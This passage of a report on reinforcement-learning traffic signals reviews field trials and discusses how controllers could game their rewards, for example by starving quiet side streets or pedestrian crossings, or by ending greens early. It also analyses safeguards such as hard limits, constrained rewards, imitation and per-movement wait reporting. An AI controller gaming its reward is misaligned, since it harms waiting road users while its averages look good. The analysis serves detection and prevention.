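| Israel, about 170 junctions | Demand and queues up to 100 metres away, measured by camera | 25 seconds saved per vehicle, on average, at 25 sampled junctions | Netivei Israel, the national road company |
| Tees Valley | A virtual model of the road network that forecasts congestion | 5,000 hours of delay saved in a year at six junctions | Tees Valley Combined Authority |
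| Beijing, 19 junctions | Traffic flow, queue length and congestion, analysed by a large AI model | Speeds up about 21% and a congestion index down about 19% at 13 junctions | Not stated |
| Hong Kong, trial sites | Live road conditions | Average vehicle waits 5–10% shorter | Transport Department |

None of the four accounts includes pedestrian waiting times, separate results for side streets or the longest individual wait. They also don't show that any of the systems uses reinforcement learning. The Beijing software, for instance, can produce about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds and lengthen a green light by 1 to 15 seconds, but a conventional optimiser could do the same.

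The Israeli figures are the largest. At Furedeis junction, which about 80,000 vehicles cross each day, Netivei Israel estimates that the new signals save 771 hours a day, or 35 seconds per vehicle. The company chose its 25 junctions to represent different scenarios, and Globes doesn't report whether it chose them at random. If it favoured junctions where the new signals were working well, the average saving of 25 seconds would overstate the benefit across the whole programme.

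If the company measured the savings with the same cameras that control the signals, its figures would leave out the time lost by drivers more than 100 metres back. A comparison with travel times over a longer stretch of road, like the one in Lemgo, would test this.

The savings at separate junctions may not add up to a faster trip. Eitan Silberstein, who heads a technology unit at Netivei Israel, estimates that drivers use three main roads on the way to work, with five to ten junctions on each. Saving 25 seconds at every junction would shorten the trip by 6 to 12.5 minutes, a range that includes the 10 minutes he gives for an average journey. But he also notes that saving a driver 30 seconds at one junction achieves nothing if the driver loses the time at the next. Calculating the total saving therefore requires results for whole routes, which the junction figures do not provide.

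Furedeis alone would save more time in a week than the six English junctions in Tees Valley saved in a year. Spread over 365 days, the Tees Valley saving of 5,000 hours is about 2.3 hours per junction per day. If each junction carried 20,000 vehicles a day, the average driver would save less than half a second. One junction accounts for 2,780 of the 5,000 hours, leaving about 1.2 hours a day for each of the others. According to the same report, waits fell by up to 50% in some places. Both could be true if the 50% applied to a few approaches or short periods, but "up to" figures don't show what happened elsewhere at the junction.

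In Beijing, the reported measure is average speed, which can rise when traffic speeds up on a busy road at the expense of a quiet one. An official said the system's digital copy of the street includes pedestrians as well as vehicles. As in Manchester, the organisers seem to have had data about pedestrians but left them out of the headline results.

Other figures are estimates or predictions. Khaleej Times' *AI-powered traffic lights in Dubai expected to cut congestion* (2026) reports that an official expects planned signals to help reduce congestion by at least 10%. He also expects other projects to contribute, so even a 10% fall would not measure the effect of the signals.

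Google's Green Light project uses driving patterns from Google Maps to recommend signal timing changes to cities, rather than controlling signals directly. According to *Mobilitate urbană cu AI*, from the Romanian technology site Playtech, Google estimates up to 30% fewer stops and up to 10% lower emissions at junctions. Playtech notes that navigation data describe drivers well but may contain much less about people walking, using wheelchairs or waiting for buses. A recommendation based on such data could shorten car journeys, while its effects on these people could be harder to detect.

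### Why the trials report no gaming

The published accounts from Manchester, Cambridge and Lemgo contain no confirmed case of a learning traffic signal gaming its reward on the street. Such a case would be unlikely to appear in them, because the systems' developers and hosts wrote most of the accounts and focused on average performance. A resident's complaint about a long red light would appear in a council's records, where staff might attribute the delay to a broken detector. The complaint would also need careful investigation, because bad timings can come from a bad reward or from the kinds of mismatch between simulator and street that Al Rafi and colleagues tested.

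The lack of cases of reward gaming may be partly because few learning signals have run on a street. The trials in Greater Manchester, Cambridge, Peterborough and Lemgo covered about 20 junctions, and not all of them ran continuously. If controllers gamed the reward at one junction in 20, a group of 20 junctions would contain no cases about 36% of the time. If observers noticed only half of the cases, they would have about a 60% chance of finding none. Both calculations treat the junctions as independent, but a single controller ran five of those in Manchester, so the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest.

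Other projects used simulated traffic or controlled something other than signals. *Assessment of Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Hardware in the Loop Simulation* tested a learning system called MARLIN for a junction in Burlington, Ontario, by connecting a real signal controller to a traffic simulator. *Project KISLEK*, Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's follow-up to Lemgo, set out to coordinate several junctions in Bremerhaven, also in simulation. According to *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), most field experiments with reinforcement learning in transport have involved connected and automated vehicles. The largest put learned controllers in 100 cars on a motorway in Nashville in November 2022.

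The number of street trials is uncertain, though. Fraunhofer's *Traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence* quotes Müller saying his team was the first in the world to test deep reinforcement learning on traffic lights under real conditions, but Vivacity's first installation dates from January 2020. If one team in this small field could overlook another's trial, both may have missed others.

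A second possible reason is that engineers prevented the gaming. In Lemgo, Müller's team blocked phase changes that would have scored well but treated road users badly, and checked the controller's choices against safety and traffic rules before they reached the lights. In Cambridge, VivaCity added an option to run the phases in a fixed order, which makes it harder to skip a quiet one. The trial summaries do not list all the limits at each site, and in particular whether there was a maximum green time or a maximum wait for pedestrians. Without that information, good behaviour on the street cannot be credited to the reward.

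The third possibility is that some gaming occurred but did not show up in the averages. In VivaCity's comparison, the average journey became 12 seconds shorter. The average would be the same if 99% of journeys became about 15 seconds shorter and the other 1%, about 577 of the 57,660 journeys, became five minutes longer. There is no evidence that this happened in Salford, but nobody could detect it from the published figures.

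Vehicle averages leave out pedestrians entirely, which is worse than diluting their delays. Somebody would probably report a crossing that never turned green, but a wait that grew from one minute to three is much easier to miss. Finding it would require a record of individual waits, and none of the published trial results includes one.

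## Preventing and detecting reward gaming

The strongest protection against starvation is software between the learned controller and the lights, blocking any choice that would break a fixed limit, much as Müller's team blocked certain phase changes in Lemgo. This works whatever the reward is. Changing the reward is a weaker remedy, because a controller will still leave someone at red if that scores best. Training a controller to imitate existing signals gives even less certainty. Testing doesn't prevent failures by itself, but it can catch those the other remedies miss.

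### Limits in the signal controller

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum green | Flickering between phases | The shortest permitted green may still score best |
| Maximum green | Holding one phase for ever | Alternating between two busy phases and never serving a third |
| Fixed phase order | Skipping a quiet phase | Very unequal greens |
| Longest permitted red | A long wait for the next green | A green too short to clear the queue |

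A maximum green of 120 seconds ends permanent starvation at a junction with two phases, but the side street may still get very little. Suppose the main road has two lanes with a permanent queue, the side street has one lane, the minimum green is 7 seconds and each change loses 5 seconds. During green, the main road then discharges 1 vehicle a second and the side street 0.5. In the long run, a throughput reward is highest when the main road always gets 120 seconds and the side street gets 7.

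Each cycle lasts 137 seconds and serves an average of 3.5 side-street vehicles, or 92 an hour. If 150 arrive each hour, the queue grows by 58 an hour. A driver who joins it after the first hour waits about 38 minutes, even though the light turns green every 137 seconds and the controller stays within its limits. One remedy is to keep the side street's light green until a gap appears in its traffic, as an ordinary actuated signal does.

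A maximum green protects people less when there are more phases. In a fixed order of four phases, the fourth could stay red for 380 seconds while the other three run for 120 seconds each. In a free order, the fourth might never get a green. A maximum red prevents both problems, but it has to be compatible with the other limits. With eight phases and the same minimum green and lost time, every phase is red for at least 89 seconds per cycle, so no controller could run all eight in order and keep every red below 60 seconds.

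A fixed order also gave longer average travel times than a free order in the Amsterdam experiments. *GuideLight* reports that most signal equipment supports only a repeating cycle, so a fixed order may be the only option on many streets.

A controller with a bad reward can still perform badly when its signal timings are limited. Alsaqabi's throughput controller could not starve any phase, but it still caused more delay than a fixed-time plan. Limits may also fail if they depend on a detector. If the maximum green timer starts only when another phase has a call, a cyclist whom the detector misses will not start it.

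### Limits inside the reward

Some designers build the same kinds of limits into training instead of the signal equipment. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) describes three: a maximum green time, a limit on skipping phases, and a limit on how many times in a row the controller may pass over the same light. The penalty for breaking a limit is averaged over all the lights, so with twelve lights, neglecting one brings only a twelfth of the penalty for neglecting all of them. The third limit also counts turns rather than seconds, so if a light may miss three turns and each lasts up to 125 seconds, drivers there can wait more than six minutes.

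A designer can instead limit the wait itself. Training then looks for the highest reward among policies that keep the longest wait, W, below a limit, L. A common method subtracts λ × (W − L) from the reward and adjusts λ after each round:

new λ = the larger of 0 and (old λ + η × (W − L)),

where η is a small step size. While the longest wait is above the limit, λ rises and long waits become more costly. When it is below the limit, λ falls. The designer chooses a limit in seconds, which is easier to justify to the public than a weight.

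This method usually controls an average over many simulated runs. If the limit is 120 seconds, nine runs with a longest wait of 100 seconds each and one with 300 would meet it exactly. The method also fails at an oversaturated junction, where no policy can meet the limit for long, so λ keeps rising until the original reward hardly matters.

*FairSCOSCA* (2026) lists several earlier learning controllers that were built for fairness. One measures fairness by the longest delay of any vehicle, and another by the variation in waiting times. Variation is the riskier choice, because it is lowest when all waits are equal, even if they are all long. *FairSCOSCA* itself adds fairness to SCOOT and SCATS, which are not learning controllers, so adding fairness does not require reinforcement learning.

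A limit on the longest wait also does not reward helping whoever has waited second-longest. The growing penalty that Raeis and Leon-Garcia used avoids this, though it sets no maximum wait.

### Combining queues and waits

*Reinforcement Learning Traffic Optimization for Smart Cities* (2025), a preprint, compares a waiting-time reward, a queue reward and a weighted sum of the two in SUMO, first at one junction and then at two close together. Under the waiting-time reward, the average wait fell from over 20 seconds to under 5 during training. Under the queue reward, the queue peaked at nearly 800 vehicles and later shrank almost to nothing, but the longest delays remained high. The weighted sum kept queues short with a lower maximum delay than the queue reward.

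The preprint's summary gives these results only as ratings such as low, moderate or high. Under the queue reward, it rates the average queue as very low but the average wait as high, although Little's law links short queues to short average waits. Both ratings could be right if the average wait covers the vehicles standing at each moment and a few had been there for a very long time. For example, two cars that have each waited ten minutes form a short queue with an average wait of 600 seconds. That would be a sign of starvation, but this explanation is only a guess without separate figures for each lane.

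Training began with equal weights but was more stable with 0.99 on the queue and 0.01 on waiting. As in Samad's reward, waiting counts for more than one would expect from its weight. The two terms are equal for a car that has waited 99 seconds, and after ten minutes the waiting term is about six times the queue term.

The controller's state contained only queue lengths. A car that had just stopped and one that had stood for ten minutes produced the same state, so the controller could not learn to prioritize the car that had waited longer. A penalty for long waits works best if the state also includes waiting times.

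### Penalties for changing phase

Flickering wastes green time and confuses drivers, so many rewards subtract points for each phase change. If the penalty is too large, the controller goes back to holding one phase green.

This happens most easily with a short horizon. Suppose the main road is empty, one car stands on the side street, and the controller loses a point at each decision while the car waits. At a discount factor of 0.8, the discounted penalties for leaving it there forever add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 points. If the penalty for changing the signal is more than 5 points, the best policy is never to give the car a green light, even though nobody else is using the junction.

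A long horizon helps, but only if the count is complete. In the earlier example of a side street where a car arrives every 50 seconds, interrupting the main road cost 37.5 points. Serving the side street takes two changes, so a penalty of P points per change raises this to 37.5 + 2P. The same fluid model then gives these intervals between side-street greens:

| Penalty per change | Complete count | Sensor that counts at most two cars |
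|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 seconds | 61 seconds |
| 10 | 76 seconds | 76 seconds |
| 30 | 99 seconds | 99 seconds |
| 40 | 108 seconds | Never |
| 200 | 209 seconds | Never |

The longest intervals are underestimates, because several cars would need a longer green than one car would. With the limited sensor, raising the penalty from 30 to 40 points turns a wait of under two minutes into permanent starvation, so a designer who raised it step by step would get little warning.

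A waiting term can offset the penalty for changing the signal. The reward in *Intelligent Traffic Light via Policy-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* subtracts 5 points for a change, 1 point for each stopped vehicle and half a point for each second of the stopped vehicles' average wait. If a lone car has been stopped for 8 seconds, one more decision to leave it there subtracts as much as a change, and the deduction grows as the car waits. The reward also has a term for balancing the queues between lanes, but it does little to help a lone car. If the term covers the 12 incoming lanes, it subtracts only about 0.015 points for one waiting car.

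*Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Noise Injection* (2026) focuses on unstable phase changes, which the researchers call flickers. They simulated a junction in Aguascalientes, Mexico, using a week of data from the city's sensors. Their reward divides the queue by 5,000 vehicles and the number of flickers by 100, and subtracts an extra penalty for a flicker when no vehicles are present. They also added random noise inside the neural network during training so the controller would react less to small fluctuations in traffic.

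The controller trained with a flicker penalty reportedly produced queues 40% shorter than those of the closest rivals among seven other methods. Self-organising traffic lights, a rule-based method, still changed phase least often. The rival learning controllers used the same reward where possible, so the comparison provides little evidence about the penalty's effect. Testing that effect would require training the same controller with and without the penalty. The simulation also left out pedestrians.

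The scaling penalizes one flicker as much as 50 queued vehicles, before the reward adjusts the queue term by the probability that the controller gave to its chosen action. This adjustment may create a loophole, because the controller can change its reward by becoming more or less certain of its choices, even when traffic stays the same. The published results do not show whether this happened.

### Training that stays close to accepted practice

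A controller that starts by acting like an existing signal is less likely to learn strange behaviour. The penalty for unusual driving in the highway experiments relies on this idea, and *GuideLight* applies it to signals.

*GuideLight* controls four phases in a fixed order. At each decision, it lengthens or shortens each phase by 5 seconds or leaves it unchanged, and it cannot take the cycle outside set limits. Its only traffic data are vehicle flows, which real detectors can supply every 5 or 15 minutes, so it cannot detect a single waiting driver. The cycle protects that driver by giving every phase a turn.

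Training combines the reward with imitation. For each phase, the software works out whether a "teacher" would lengthen, shorten or keep the green, and penalises the controller when its choice differs. The teacher is first a linear rule that gives each phase about 0.35 seconds of green per unit of flow, then a smooth curve, and finally SCATS, the adaptive system that GuideLight describes as the most widely used in the world.

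The researchers tested the controller in SUMO on a model of ten junctions along a road in Shaoxing, China, with traffic patterns based on 24-hour counts. Higher scores are better in every row:

| Measure | Fixed-time | SCATS | *GuideLight* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 155.95 | 161.86 | 159.63 |
| Green use | 87.57 | 92.19 | 121.80 |
| Green balance | −52.60 | −57.04 | −56.03 |
| Queue length | −82.82 | −61.30 | −55.66 |
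| Total | 108.09 | 135.71 | 169.74 |

GuideLight had the highest total of the six methods. Its cycle also grew longer as traffic increased, as an engineer would expect. Two well-known learning methods, adapted to the same fixed order, sometimes shortened the cycle when traffic grew, and their totals were lower than that of SCATS. Any authority could easily repeat this check by plotting cycle length against flow.

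The total is less convincing evidence of good service because it adds up the four quantities in the controller's own reward. Almost 30 points of the controller's 34-point lead over SCATS come from green use, and SCATS had higher throughput. The results don't include waiting times.

A controller can also raise green use by ending a green too early. Green use is the number of vehicles served times 2.5 seconds, divided by the length of the green. Suppose eight queued cars leave in the first 16 seconds of a green, and two later arrivals would cross by the 24th second. Ending the green at 16 seconds scores 125%, and waiting for the other two scores 104%. With a weight of 1 on green use, the shorter green gains 0.21 points. Leaving the two cars behind lowers the reward by 0.002 points through the queue term and by at most 0.08 through throughput, so the shorter green earns a higher reward if the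 balance term is ignored.

Imitation appears to have restrained this tendency. When the researchers trained the controller without a teacher, green use was slightly higher and the other three measures were worse. That result would be expected if the reward alone made greens too short, although the researchers do not report how long the stragglers waited.

A controller trained to imitate an existing system inherits that system's gaps. SCATS times its greens by vehicle flow, so imitating it teaches a controller nothing about how long pedestrians wait. *GuideLight* gives a mathematical guarantee about how much experience training needs, but not about fairness. The guarantee also assumes that the imitated behaviour already reaches the situations that the best policy would reach.

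### What to report beside the mean

Gaming is easiest to detect with figures that are not part of the reward. These would reveal most of the failures described so far:

| Figure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Longest wait for each movement | One driver left at red |
| 95th-percentile wait for each movement | Regular long waits on a quiet street |
| Vehicles still waiting at the end, and their waits so far | People missing from averages of finished trips |
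| Vehicles that never entered the network or that the simulator removed | Queues outside the measured roads, and teleporting |
| Pedestrian waits at each crossing | A pedestrian phase that rarely runs |
| The same figures under different traffic | Behaviour that works only in the training traffic |

Waiting times should be reported separately for each movement because percentiles for the whole junction can miss a small group of vehicles. If 5 vehicles in 1,000 wait 15 minutes, the mean rises by 4.5 seconds and the junction's 95th percentile may not change. If those 5 are the only vehicles in a left-turn lane, the mean and 95th percentile for that movement are both 15 minutes.

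*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025), which is about controlling robot vehicles rather than signals, reports a measure called maximum starvation. This is the longest unbroken period in which the average wait on any approach stays above 60 seconds. It would reveal a neglected street, but it could miss one driver's long wait because it averages across the approach. If one car has waited ten minutes and 19 others on the approach have waited 20 seconds each, the average is 49 seconds.

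Tests with shifted demand should include very quiet side streets as well as heavier traffic, because a lone driver is the hardest case for most rewards. A tester can put one car on the side street, keep the main road steadily busy and time how long the car waits, then do the same with one pedestrian. If the wait is under two minutes in all of 300 such tests with varied traffic, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of waits are longer than that, as long as real traffic resembles the tests.

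Measuring pedestrian waits on a real street may require no new sensors. If the signal logs button presses and phase changes, the time from the first press to the next pedestrian green is how long the first person to press waited. Such a log would have provided much of the information missing from the Salford and Cambridge summaries.

### Published methods on realistic networks

Researchers can also make a controller look better by choosing where and when to measure it. *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon, 2021) introduced RESCO, a shared benchmark for comparing methods that had each claimed the best results on their own scenarios. It uses SUMO models of Cologne and Ingolstadt with calibrated traffic, and tests controllers on a single junction, a corridor and a region in each city.

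The comparison covered four learning methods. IDQN and IPPO both train a separate controller for each junction and penalize waiting time, but IDQN uses deep Q-learning and IPPO uses a different learning algorithm. MPLight shares one network among all the junctions and uses pressure as its reward. FMA2C adds managing controllers that set goals for groups of junctions.

The test first reproduced the general pattern of earlier results on artificial grids. MPLight reduced delay by 11% compared with max-pressure control, close to the 13% improvement that its designers had reported, and FMA2C did 44% better than IDQN. On the city networks, the simpler methods did best. The table gives the average delay in seconds in each method's best training episode, averaged over five training runs:

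| Task | IDQN | IPPO | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingolstadt, one junction | 21.5 | 19.9 | 28.3 | 25.4 |
| Ingolstadt, corridor | 31.2 | 30.7 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| Ingolstadt, region | 59.6 | 67.7 | 78.2 | 90.4 |
| Cologne, one junction | 26.1 | 55.1 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| Cologne, corridor | 24.0 | 22.1 | 83.7 | 25.4 |
| Cologne, region | 22.1 | 21.5 | 60.4 | 33.3 |

IPPO has the lowest delay in four of the six tasks, but its training was unstable. Over the last ten episodes, IDQN did best in every task except the Cologne region. MPLight's figure of 78 seconds for the Ingolstadt region comes from its 64th episode. Its training then went wrong, and the average delay ended above 200 seconds. Ault and Sharon suspect that sharing one network among very different junctions caused this.

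These are failures to learn rather than gaming, but they affect how to test for gaming. As with the Manchester training runs, reporting only the best result can hide bad behaviour. An authority needs test results for the exact version it would install, on traffic that wasn't used to select that version.

Ault and Sharon also found that the same controller almost always performed best on average delay, trip time, waiting time and queue length. Reporting a second average therefore adds little protection against gaming. RESCO gives controllers access to the longest wait in each lane, but the published comparison does not include that measure.

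### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a system can be a safety component either because its purpose is a safety function or because its failure would endanger people or property.

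The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as an example of a high-risk system. It excludes software that only analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes. By that reasoning, a learning controller that sets the lights would be high-risk, but a service that only recommends timings to engineers might not be.

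The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would also limit the high-risk class to systems used by a road authority or traffic-system operator that a member state has named as a critical entity, meaning a provider of an essential service. The draft excludes public bodies for which traffic management is not an essential part of their general activity. The same adaptive signal could therefore be high-risk in a large city but not in a small town. An operator does not have to tell its supplier whether it has been named a critical entity.

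The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and delayed the duties. For this class, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Most of the technical standards that would help suppliers show compliance are still being developed.

The guidelines are not final either. The Commission consulted on them from 19 May to 23 June 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting them. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act.

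High-risk systems are allowed, but the supplier must assess and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, make sure the system performs accurately and as intended, and allow for human oversight. Meeting these duties could reveal that a signal starves a pedestrian crossing of green time, since people who wait too long may cross on red. But the Commission's traffic examples concern collisions, gridlock and blocked ambulances, and set no limit on how long a signal may keep anyone waiting.
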